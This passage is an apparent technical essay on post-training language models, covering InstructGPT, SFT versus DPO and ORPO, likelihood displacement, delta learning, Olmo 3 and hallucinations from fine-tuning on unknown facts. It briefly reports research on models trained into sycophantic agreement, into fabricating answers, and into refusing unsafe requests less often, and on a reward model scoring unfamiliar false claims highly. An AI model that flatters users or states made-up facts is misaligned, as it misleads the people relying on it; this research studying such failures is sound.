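| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (passage questions that need reasoning, often with numbers) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

SFT lowered scores by a few points on three of the benchmarks. PPO lowered scores much more on every benchmark except HellaSwag. Without worked examples, however, SFT caused most of the loss on DROP, where the score fell from 27.5 to 15.8 after SFT and to 13.1 after PPO.

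OpenAI's remedy was to keep training on some of GPT-3's original text during PPO. In the notation of the first section, this adds a term to the RLHF objective:

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big].$$

$x$ is a passage from the pretraining data, and $\gamma$, which OpenAI set to 27.8, controls how much the term counts. Maximising the term is ordinary next-token training. The name InstructGPT normally refers to the models trained with this mixture. They regained most of the benchmark performance lost with PPO alone, and annotators liked their answers about as much as those of the PPO-only models. They recovered less when the prompts contained no worked examples. For instance, their DROP score in that setting was still only 15.2.

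A stronger KL penalty did not work as a substitute. Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 2 on the 1.3B model, a hundred times its default, and used the pretrained model as the reference. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still did not fully recover, and the reward fell considerably. This may be because the penalty applies only to the model's answers to the prompts used in PPO, and few of those prompts resemble a reading-comprehension test. Only 2.6% of the customer prompts in the reward-model data asked questions about a supplied text. OpenAI therefore limited the side effects of preference training by using the pretraining objective for part of each update.

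The second stage also took much more computation than SFT. The 175B SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days to train, and the 175B InstructGPT model took 60. (A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second sustained for a day.) A good part of the difference came from mixing in pretraining text, which roughly doubled the training time. Both figures are small next to the 3,640 petaflop/s-days that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3.

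### More data and better-matched prompts

The SFT model learned from far less human work than the preference-trained model did. Paid contractors wrote 12,725 training demonstrations for the SFT model to copy, while the rankings used for preference training covered between about 130,000 and 300,000 answers. PPO then trained the model on 256,000 answers it generated itself.

Even the count of 12,725 demonstrations overstates their variety, because many were very similar. Contractors often wrote one instruction with several examples of how to follow it, and OpenAI then made multiple training prompts from that instruction by selecting different examples.

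The two training stages also used different prompts. Customers had written only 11% of the SFT training prompts, compared with 80% of the reward-model prompts and all of the PPO prompts. The test prompts also came from customers, but ones whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. SFT prompts averaged 408 tokens, PPO prompts 166 and test prompts 115. The preference-trained model was therefore trained on prompts much more like those in the test, which could explain some of its advantage regardless of the form of feedback.

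Another comparison in the paper shows how much the choice of prompts can matter. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which turn standard language tasks into instructions. The FLAN model won only 30% of comparisons against the SFT model, which was trained on about 13,000 demonstrations, and the T0 model won 27%. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to the collections' emphasis on tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification, when customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming.

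That result weakens the simplest objection, that InstructGPT won only because it had more data, since nearly eighty times as many examples did not make up for the wrong kind of prompt. But it strengthens the objection about the prompts, because the second stage had better-matched prompts.

A cleaner experiment would have had contractors write demonstrations for the same 33,207 prompts whose answers they ranked, then compared SFT on those demonstrations with the full method. OpenAI did not include this comparison, which would have cost more. It also did not run SFT on the top-ranked answer to each prompt, which would have shown how much of the gain required reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues mention that others could try imitating a subset of the comparison data.

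PPO also started from a separate model rather than the 16-epoch SFT baseline. That model was trained on the demonstrations for two epochs, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The final results seemed fairly insensitive to the choice of starting model, so this mismatch between the two models probably matters less than the differences in the data.

### Held-out annotators

The annotators who judged the models came from the team that had supplied the training labels, as apparently also happened in the Reddit study. OpenAI therefore hired a separate group who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team and ranked the models similarly overall.

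Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether reward models could predict the choices of annotators whose judgements were not in their training data. They divided the training annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for annotators in their training data. Two training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the small drop suggests that the reward models had mostly learned preferences the annotators shared.

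These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on the quirks of a few annotators, but they are less informative about users in general. The held-out annotators came from the same contracting services as the original team, and neither group had written the customers' prompts. Annotators had to infer from the prompt alone what a customer wanted.

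## What training on good answers does to bad answers

OpenAI did not run SFT on the answers its annotators ranked highest, so the InstructGPT results don't show how much a model can learn from good answers alone. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) tested this in *ORPO* with OPT-350M, a small base model from Meta. They used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of dialogues in which each prompt has a chosen and a rejected reply, and trained the model only on the chosen ones. The chosen replies became more likely, as expected, but so did the rejected replies, and some ended up more likely than the chosen ones.

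This was a single run with a very small model. Other researchers have since used larger models to compare SFT on a set of good answers with preference tuning on the same answers, each paired with a worse one. In several of these comparisons, SFT made the model worse and preference tuning made it better.

### A bad answer in the right style

Hong and colleagues explain the pilot result by saying that SFT has no penalty for rejected answers. That isn't quite exact, because SFT lowers the probability of every alternative to the demonstrated token, as the section on Reddit summaries showed. But it doesn't specifically penalize the rejected answer. Because the model uses the same parameters to score every answer, an update that makes polite, relevant replies more likely will raise the probability of both good and bad replies of that kind.

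Suppose a base model gives a good answer to a prompt with probability 0.10, a bad answer in a similar style with probability 0.10, and an off-topic answer with probability 0.80. Each answer has a weight, and its probability is its weight divided by the total. SFT on the good answer adds 2 to the log-weights of both the good and bad answers because they share a style, and another 0.2 to the good answer's log-weight for its quality. The good answer's weight grows by a factor of $e^{2.2} \approx 9.0$ and the bad answer's by $e^{2} \approx 7.4$, while the off-topic answer's weight stays the same. The new probabilities are about 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33, so the bad answer's probability has roughly tripled even though the model never trained on it.

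The example depends on style changing much more than quality. If both log-weights had risen by 2, the bad answer would have stayed at about 0.11. Style plausibly does change faster, because almost every demonstration has the same tone and format, so thousands of updates push in the same direction, while what makes an answer good varies more from prompt to prompt.

The bad answer's probability also stops rising eventually. Doubling the amount of training in the example brings it to 0.38, but after that the off-topic answer has little probability left to lose, so any further gain for the good answer must come from the bad one. A perfectly trained model would give the bad answer no probability if it never appeared in the demonstrations. In practice, developers stop training long before that point.

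### What the pair cancels

Write $s$ for the log-weight of the style and $q$ for that of the quality. The good answer has both and the bad answer has only the style, so

$$\log \pi_\theta(\text{good}) - \log \pi_\theta(\text{bad}) = (s + q) - s + \text{constant} = q + \text{constant}.$$

Preference tuning with DPO depends on the policy only through this difference. Style cancels out, so the training changes only quality. In the table, an added preference step raises $q$ by 2.

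| | Good | Bad, similar style | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| After SFT on the good answer | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| After preference tuning only | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| After both | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Preference tuning alone suppresses the bad answer but leaves the off-topic answer at a probability of nearly half, since the pair contains no information about it. SFT alone suppresses the off-topic answer but not the bad one. This is a reason to use both, in addition to the practical ones in the first section. The changes to $s$ and $q$ add up, however, so in this example the developer gets the same result by running SFT first or making both changes at once.

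### One stage instead of two

Hong and colleagues' method, ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), makes both changes at once. It starts from a base model and trains on preference pairs with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) + \lambda\left[-\log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

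$P_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so longer answers aren't at a disadvantage. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is also averaged per token, and $\lambda$ scales the penalty.

If $P_\theta$ is 0.5 for both answers, the odds are equal and the term in brackets is 0.69. If the chosen answer rises to 0.6 and the rejected one falls to 0.4, the odds ratio is 2.25 and the term drops to 0.37. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the penalty then adds only 0.09 to an SFT loss of 0.51. Hong and colleagues argue that a mild penalty like this is enough, and that a harsher one could damage a model that is still learning the basic format. When they repeated the OPT-350M run with the penalty added at $\lambda = 1$, the rejected replies became less likely, while the chosen ones rose about as much as before.

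ORPO also needs no reference model, so it takes only two passes per pair of answers. DPO takes four because it runs both the policy and the reference model on each answer.

Hong and colleagues tested ORPO on Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, using UltraFeedback, a public set of preference-labeled answers from many models. On AlpacaEval 1.0, GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Phi-2's win rate was 48.4% after SFT, 50.6% after SFT and DPO, and 71.8% after ORPO. The standard errors are a little under 2 points, so noise could explain the gain from DPO but not the much larger gain from ORPO.

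DPO's failure to help probably reflects poor baselines, though, because other developers have used SFT followed by DPO successfully. Hong and colleagues report that Llama 2 7B's outputs "could not be evaluated" after one epoch of SFT and three of DPO, and the same was true after SFT alone. Zephyr, a version of Mistral 7B that other developers trained with SFT and then DPO, offers a fairer comparison. Its better version scored 90.6% on the same test, compared with 87.9% and 91.4% for two ORPO versions of Mistral 7B. ORPO's 21-point lead over DPO therefore disappears, although the comparison isn't perfectly controlled because Zephyr's SFT stage used 20,000 additional dialogues.

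Results on smaller models are similarly mixed. A reward model trained on the same preference data scored ORPO's responses higher than SFT's in 69% to 84% of comparisons across three sizes of OPT and two datasets. It scored ORPO's responses higher than DPO's in 42% to 51% of comparisons at the two smaller sizes, and in 58% and 71% at 1.3 billion parameters.

The case for a second signal is therefore much better than the case for a second step. Adding information about rejected answers improved on SFT throughout, and putting it in the same stage did roughly as well as a competent two-stage procedure. ORPO still uses preference pairs, so it doesn't show that developers can manage with demonstrations alone. (Advocates of very small, carefully chosen SFT sets make that separate argument.)

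Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ASFT*, propose another single-stage loss, with one term that raises the chosen answer's probability and another that lowers the rejected answer's. They criticize losses based on Bradley-Terry, including DPO's, for lowering the rejected answer's probability faster than they raise the chosen one's. If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.20 and the rejected one 0.05, the loss is four times as steep for the rejected answer. This analysis assumes training can adjust the two probabilities independently, but in a real model they depend on shared parameters, so the effects can go beyond a difference in speed.

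### When both answers become less likely

As the first section noted, the DPO loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, and this often happens in practice. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compares models before and after DPO and finds that both chosen and rejected answers become much less likely, on training and test data.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen answers' probability. The lost probability has to go to other answers. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those answers are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

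They produced both kinds by using DPO to train models on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-word answers. When Llama 3 8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to "yes" with different capitals or spacing. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

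This can happen because of the same cancellation that makes preference pairs useful. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and scores the token by how well its vector matches the model's internal representation of the text so far. Training on a pair moves that representation in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If each vector were a single number for agreement, with 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never", then "No" minus "Never" would be +0.5, which points towards "Yes". Both words express disagreement, so the subtraction removes most of it and leaves only the difference, which is positive because "No" is the weaker disagreement.

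Suppose "No" starts with a probability of 0.85, "Yes" with 0.10 and "Never" with 0.05. If the representation moves by 2 in the positive direction, the scores change by +2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". "No" is now about 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, so the preference loss has fallen. But the probability of "Yes" has risen to 0.86. These numbers are only illustrative, because real vectors have thousands of dimensions and training changes them too. However, Razin and colleagues derive the same dependence on the difference between the vectors.

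For longer answers, they developed a score for how similar a model's internal representations of the two answers are. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different levels of similarity. The chosen answers' probability fell most with the most similar pairs and rose with the least similar ones. The amount of wording the two answers shared did not predict the falls.

In a more worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two answers from the model for each request and treated a refusal as better than compliance. The model already refused most of the time, so for more than 70% of the requests both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and both models showed similar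 drops on requests not used in training.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers turned the drop into an increase. Adding an SFT term on the chosen answers also prevented the drop, but improved refusals less. The choice of pairs therefore caused the problem at least as much as the loss did. These results also complicate Raschka's advice to use rejected answers that are plausible and differ from the chosen ones in only one quality. Such pairs are informative for an annotator, but if the model represents the two answers almost identically, training on them can make unintended answers more likely.

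DPO has improved many models at general instruction following, so Razin and colleagues conclude that displacement is often benign there. But it can also ruin a model if training continues long enough. *GroupDPO* (2026) takes a 7B Olmo 3 model that has already been through SFT and trains it with a variant of DPO that compares groups of answers. Without an SFT term, the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 38.2 after 200 steps and zero after 1,139. With the term and the same $\beta$, it was 46.5 after 1,139 steps.

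### Preferring a weak answer to a weaker one

If preference tuning learns from the difference between two answers, the better answer may not need to be very good. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) tested this by training models on answers no better than their own.

Their clearest experiment used the number of bold section headings in an answer as a stand-in for quality. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per answer on average. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4, as expected when a model copies its examples. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model made nearly every word a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, while pairs with three headings in both answers hardly changed it. The model had learned to write more headings from examples that all had fewer than it normally wrote.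 The result also shows that preference tuning can push a trait far past the point where it is useful.

Geng and colleagues filtered UltraFeedback to keep only answers from models weaker than the Llama 3 models they were training. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, SFT on the chosen answers lowered the average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same chosen answers, each paired with its rejected answer, raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

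In another test, Geng and colleagues paired Llama 3.1 8B's own answers, as the chosen ones, with rejected answers from the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the 8B model's average score by 1.2 points, while DPO on the pairs raised it by 0.4. DPO with the preference reversed lowered it by 0.7, so the small gain probably depended on which answers were preferred and not just on running DPO.

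Gains were larger for Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks after SFT. The original Tülu 3 preference data contained answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o judgements that cost about $10,000. DPO on this data raised the average to 63.0. Geng and colleagues instead paired answers from Qwen 2.5 3B with answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and always labelled the 3B model's answer as preferred, without using a judge. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 63.4, although the 3B model itself scored only 57.5 and the 1.5B model 45.8. When they later had GPT-4o label the same pairs, its labels matched the ranking by size 80.5% of the time.

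Geng and colleagues also compared how much SFT and DPO depend on the quality of the chosen answers. SFT helped only when the answers came from a Qwen model stronger than Tülu, and answers from stronger models helped more. DPO helped even with chosen answers from the 1.5B model, but using models larger than 3B added little further benefit. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model did better than SFT on answers from the 72B model. However, Tülu had already been through SFT on answers from humans and GPT-4o, so it may have had little left to gain from more SFT.

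### Why the difference can be better than either answer

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their claim for logistic regression, a much simpler model that sorts inputs into two classes. Each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on its cosine with the ideal direction. Let the student's cosine be $\alpha_0$, and let the cosines of the two models that supply the chosen and rejected labels be $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$. Preference tuning moves the student roughly along the chosen model's direction minus the rejected model's. The useful part of that movement is proportional to

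$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2).$$

This is positive whenever the chosen model is better than the rejected one, even if the student is better than both. If the two models differ by 0.2, it is 0.15 for a student at 0.5 and about 0.02 for a student at 0.95, so a nearly perfect student gains little.

The two models' errors also remain after the subtraction. In a space with many dimensions, these errors are almost always unrelated to the student's own, so they do little harm at first. But the student learns them if it trains for too long, and training also fails if they happen to reinforce a fault the student already has. Language models built from similar data may well share faults, so this part of the proof is less reassuring for them than for randomly chosen directions.

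Geng and colleagues used DPO to train Tülu on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. But training Tülu to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse than it had been before DPO. In both cases, the chosen and rejected answers became less likely during training. They suspect that Tülu was learning to avoid rejected answers that were much better than its own.

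### Olmo 3 and the order of the stages

*Olmo 3* (2025) applies delta learning to a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The developers started with a 7B model that had already been through extensive SFT. They collected chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, then compared further SFT on the chosen answers with DPO on the pairs. The table shows the results alongside the comparisons by Geng and colleagues. Each row uses its own benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

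| Model | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Before | SFT on chosen | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | weaker models | still weaker answers | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | weaker models | still weaker answers | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | its own | Llama 3.2 3B | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

In every row, most of the gap between SFT and DPO comes from SFT making the model worse. DPO improved the models by 0.4 to 2.6 points. All three models had already been through SFT, so the table provides little evidence about whether a base model should learn from good answers first.

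The Olmo result is harder to explain than the others. Qwen3 32B is clearly the better model, averaging 83.2 on these ten benchmarks, yet SFT on its answers lowered Olmo's score on every one. The developers conjecture that the answers were worse than those in Olmo's earlier SFT data, much of which came from other strong reasoning models. They didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't fully agree with the finding on Tülu that SFT helps when the answers come from a stronger model. The settings of the additional SFT run may also have contributed.

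DPO also had mixed results. The Olmo model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 58.8 to 66.3, but its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

The developers also compared different sequences of training stages on the 7B model. The final stage is reinforcement learning, in which programs check the answers to mathematics and coding problems and another model judges more open-ended answers.

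| Stages | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

DPO and reinforcement learning each improved the scores, and using both improved them most. Each score comes from a single run, and results on some of the benchmarks vary by a point or more between runs, so the difference between the two middle rows is too small to be meaningful. The developers did not test a single-stage method such as ORPO, so the results show that DPO was useful between SFT and reinforcement learning, but not that it had to be a separate stage.

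For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without a long chain of thought, the developers first tried to improve their preference data by using better models and a better judge. This made the trained model worse. They think this happened because most of the answers were now good, so the answers in each pair were too similar in quality. They fixed the problem by always including answers from weak models and using the worst answer to each prompt as the rejected one.

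A wide contrast has its own drawback, because a large model's answers differ from a small one's in more than quality. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that a model can pick up a tendency to agree with the user from preference pairs with neutral content, and its tests include pairs that favor a large model's answer over a small one's. In the Olmo data, the larger model's answers were also longer, and models trained on the pairs became wordier. For ordinary conversation, the developers therefore dropped pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens.

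## When the demonstration contains facts the model does not know

A correct, well-written answer can still be a bad example for a particular model. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued this in a 2023 talk at Berkeley, which the technology news site The Decoder summarised. Suppose a demonstration pairs a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". If the model learned that fact in pretraining, the example trains it to answer from what it has learned. If it didn't, the example trains it to produce a plausible film title without knowing the right one. Researchers call the resulting false statements hallucinations.

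Yoav Goldberg (2023) expanded on the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. He had wondered why developers used reinforcement learning when SFT was so much easier. The usual complaint, that SFT penalises harmless differences in wording, did not persuade him, because SFT works well in practice. Schulman's argument persuaded him, but only for questions that a model must answer from memory. It does not apply to summaries, because the facts are in the prompt, or to short stories, because they need no facts.

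Suppose a model is trained to answer a question from memory, but it doesn't know the answer. According to Goldberg, it may memorise that one question and answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may learn, more generally, to make things up.

A model may also know facts that the annotator doesn't. If the annotator then writes "I don't know", the model learns to withhold what it knows. Goldberg expected both problems in models trained to copy ChatGPT's answers, a method many developers were then using. Such a model would make up answers to questions that only ChatGPT could answer, and would claim not to know facts that ChatGPT lacked, even when it knew them itself.

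A reader commenting on Goldberg's note objected that InstructGPT invented facts more often after preference training than after SFT alone. But that result came from tasks where the prompt supplied the facts, and Goldberg's argument does not cover those tasks.

More careful annotators would not solve the problem, because the demonstration is already true. The best answer is "Solo" if the model knows the film and "I don't know" if it doesn't. A hedged answer would be too uncertain for a model that knows the film and still a guess for one that doesn't. The annotator has to write one answer in advance, usually without being able to see what the model knows, and developers often reuse the same demonstrations for several models.

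### Scoring the model's own answers

Suppose that, instead of supplying an answer, the developer lets the model write one and gives it 1 point if it is right, $-c$ if it is wrong and 0 for "I don't know". If the model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - c(1-p),$$

which is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 3$, answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. With $c = 1$, the threshold is 50%. With $c = 0$, a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right.

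If $c = 3$ and the model gets a question right nine times in ten, the average reward for answering is 0.6, so training makes the model more willing to answer. A guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 attempts and has an average reward of $-2.99$, so training makes the model more likely to say "I don't know". The developer applies the same rule to both questions and needs a way to check answers, but not a list of what the model knows. A model with different knowledge would learn to abstain on different questions.

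Reinforcement learning can teach a model to say "I don't know" appropriately only if something inside the model distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't. Schulman thought that models could make this distinction at least for simple questions. The model must also say "I don't know" occasionally, or there is nothing to reward. Goldberg therefore suggests teaching the phrase with some SFT first. Schulman similarly uses SFT to teach a model how to express uncertainty and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

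Goldberg's conclusion that developers "must use RL" is weaker than it sounds, because he counts any method with an external scoring function as reinforcement learning. Sampling several answers and running SFT on the best-scoring one would qualify.

Human comparisons also fit the scheme less well than a fixed score does. Annotators may agree that a right answer beats "I don't know" and that "I don't know" beats a wrong answer, but how confident the model should be before answering depends on the sizes of the two gaps. A Bradley-Terry reward model infers those sizes from how consistently annotators choose. If they prefer the right answer to an abstention 73% of the time, and the abstention to a wrong answer 95% of the time, the gaps are 1 and 3, and the model should answer when it is at least 75% sure. If they prefer the abstention to a wrong answer only 73% of the time, the threshold falls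 to 50%. Disagreement among annotators would then affect how often the model guesses, which presumably nobody intended. Schulman complained that a reward model built from rankings gives little indication of how much better one answer is than another.

### Fine-tuning on new facts

Schulman and Goldberg had little direct evidence for the argument when they made it. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. Their questions came from a public dataset built on Wikidata and had short answers about people, places and works.

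The researchers first established what the model knew. They put each question to it in ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen worked examples, and collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples from each prompt. They classed a fact as "unknown" if none of these 170 answers was right (36% of the questions). When asked where Benedict is located, for instance, the model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never Hubbard County, which is correct. A fact was "highly known" if the model's most likely answer was right for all ten prompts (24%), and "maybe known" if it was right for only some of them (23%).

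Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones much more slowly. Accuracy on separate development questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples barely changed the results. By 50 epochs the model had learned all the examples, and accuracy had fallen more when the set contained more unknown facts.

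The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of models trained on a single type of fact. None of the test questions appeared in training.

| Facts in training | All questions, stopped early | All questions, 50 epochs | Highly known, stopped early | Highly known, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

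After long training on unknown facts, the model wrongly answered nearly half of the questions it had reliably gotten right before fine-tuning. The most effective training examples contained facts that the model only sometimes got right. Training on those seems to have helped it use other facts it knew unreliably, so SFT taught it more than how to format an answer.

Across all the mixtures, a simple linear formula predicted test accuracy fairly well:

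$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. Each unknown fact learned therefore cost slightly more than a known one gained. The damage extended to kinds of question that were absent from training, with coefficients of 3.2 and $-3.0$. Learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers with no basis in its knowledge, as Schulman predicted.

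Another objection from Goldberg's readers was that fine-tuning all of a model's weights would simply store the new facts, as pretraining does. In the experiment, PaLM 2-S did store them, but slowly, and it lost some old ones in the process.

There is another explanation for the damage. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in two open models from 2024, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They trained the 1.5B Qwen model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on known facts kept out of training reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they trained it only on known facts, its accuracy fell by almost nothing.

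They then trained the model on made-up facts and found that the harm depended heavily on what the invented things were called. Learning that a place called "Bergadena" is in Greece led to mistakes about real cities such as Milan, and more such facts did more damage. When the names were random codes such as "Loc_fcfb42", even a million new facts did almost no harm. Kaplan and colleagues had reasoned that if SFT teaches a habit of answering without knowledge, the names shouldn't matter. They conclude that the main cause is instead interference, in which new facts overwrite old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

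This weakens Schulman's account of Gekhman and colleagues' result but doesn't quite refute it, because a model could learn to make up answers about things that look like codes while still answering questions about cities normally.

Kaplan and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no preference data. They train the model on known facts for one epoch, freeze a copy, and then continue SFT on all the data with a penalty for departing from the copy's output probabilities. With the penalty, held-out accuracy fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. The penalty resembles the KL term in RLHF, except that it averages over the training examples instead of the model's own answers. It also helped on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instruction data. Factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak under standard SFT but 1.7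 points with the penalty, and the penalised model followed instructions at least as well.

### What a model does when it doesn't know

Both studies mainly measure damage to knowledge the model already had. Schulman is at least as worried about questions the model cannot answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this directly on Llama 2 7B in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*.

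Their explanation starts from the training loss. When an example is unfamiliar, the model can't easily connect the question with its answer, but it can still lower the loss by learning what the answers to unfamiliar questions tend to be. The best such blind guess is

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P}\; -\!\!\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \log P(y_i),$$

which is simply the mix of answers among the unfamiliar examples. It is the same matching of proportions that made the model in the first section name the wrong South African president one time in ten.

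Kang and colleagues found that a model learns how to guess from the training examples it can't answer. They fine-tuned two models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. In the first model's training set, the correct answers were spread evenly across A, B, C and D. In the second's, the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. Both models tended to answer familiar test questions correctly. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's answers moved towards an even split among all four letters, and the second's towards an even split between B and C.

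With reinforcement learning, the model still had a default response to unfamiliar questions, but the developers could choose it through the reward. Kang and colleagues ran PPO with 2 points for a right answer, $-3$ for a wrong one, and either $-3$ or 0 for abstaining. A random guess among four letters scores $-1.75$ on average, which is better than $-3$ but worse than 0. As questions became less familiar, the model that got $-3$ for abstaining guessed more often, and the model that got 0 abstained more often.

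### Demonstrations built around the model's knowledge

A developer can also probe what the model knows before writing the demonstrations. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model, replaced the answers to those with "I don't know", and ran ordinary SFT. The model trained on the original answers, stopped early, got 43 of every 100 test questions right and 57 wrong. The model trained on the edited answers got about 36 right and 22 wrong, and declined to answer about 41. Its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8% even after 50 epochs, while the first model's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

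The new model gave about seven fewer right answers and about 35 fewer wrong ones. Under the scoring rule above, this raises its score if a wrong answer loses more than about 0.2 points.

However, the labels have to match what the model knows. Kang and colleagues trained one Llama 2 model with "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar trivia questions, and another with the same number of such answers assigned without regard to familiarity. The first model abstained more often as questions became less familiar, while the second abstained at about the same rate however familiar the question was.

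According to Gekhman and colleagues, the Llama 3 developers applied this principle by keeping their instruction examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

This is the best reply to Goldberg's claim that SFT cannot teach a model to be honest about what it knows. Part of his argument still holds, because the developer has to sample the model's own answers and check them against the truth before writing the labels. A fixed set of human demonstrations would not be enough, and the developer has to repeat the sampling and checking for each new model. But once the labels exist, the developer can train the model by imitation alone, without preference pairs, a reward model or a second training stage.

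The method is harder to apply to long answers. A biography may contain ten facts that the model knows and three that it doesn't, and a suitable demonstration would include only the ten. Kang and colleagues point out that writing such answers for each model could be expensive, whereas a scoring rule can penalise each false statement in whatever the model writes.

### When scoring rewards a confident guess

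A person or a model has to check long answers, and a reward model has gaps in its own knowledge. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on biographies and plot summaries written by GPT-3.5, which an automatic fact-checker had scored by giving 2 points for each true statement and $-3$ for each false one. Some of the high-scoring answers contained facts that the reward model, built on Llama 2 7B, could not recognise as true, so it learned to give high scores to unfamiliar claims in general, including false ones.

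Another reward model learned from answers written by Llama 2. Llama 2's claims about unfamiliar topics were usually wrong, so they mostly had low scores in this data, and the reward model learned to give such claims low scores. The table shows the share of claims that were true in answers from models trained in three ways.

| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on reference texts | 47% | 45% |
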